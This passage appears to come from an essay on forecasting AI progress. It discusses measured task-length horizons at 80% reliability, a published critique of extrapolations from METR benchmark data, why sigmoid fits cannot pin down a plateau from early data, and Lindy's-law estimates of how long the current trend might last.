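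On the same curves, however, the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success in October fell less steeply with task length. This calculation is rough because it extends the curves to much shorter tasks than those used to fit them. But it is consistent with Naam's (2026) criticism, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that reliability on real work has grown far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's data implied. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills, and a specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster.

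### The cost of assuming a plateau

A forecaster who fits a sigmoid to an accuracy score can fix the ceiling at 100%. The time horizon has no known ceiling, so the forecaster must estimate it from the data. Early data contain almost no information about it, because a sigmoid is nearly exponential well below its midpoint. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves this early part almost unchanged. With a doubling time of seven months, raising the ceiling 100-fold moves the midpoint only 46 months later. The ceiling and midpoint trade off against each other much as the exponent and floor do in a scaling-law fit.

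A small dip in the last few points can therefore produce a sigmoid with a low ceiling that appears to fit very well. Extrapolating a straight line errs in the other direction, because it means assuming that no limit will matter within the forecast. A sigmoid makes a forecast more cautious only if there is independent evidence for where it levels off.

Astral Codex Ten gives two earlier examples of such mistakes. Official forecasts repeatedly predicted that annual solar installations would level off, and United Nations projections repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise, but both trends continued for years. By contrast, an engineer could have worked out in advance that ramjet aircraft would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h.

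Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law for processes that nobody understands well. Under this law, a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. If AI progress has followed one trend for seven years, the chance that the trend ends within t more years is t/(7 + t), or 22% for two years. The answer depends on when the trend began. If the relevant trend is the faster growth that started in early 2024, it was about two years old when Ge and colleagues published their paper, and the same rule gives a 50% chance that it ends within two more years.
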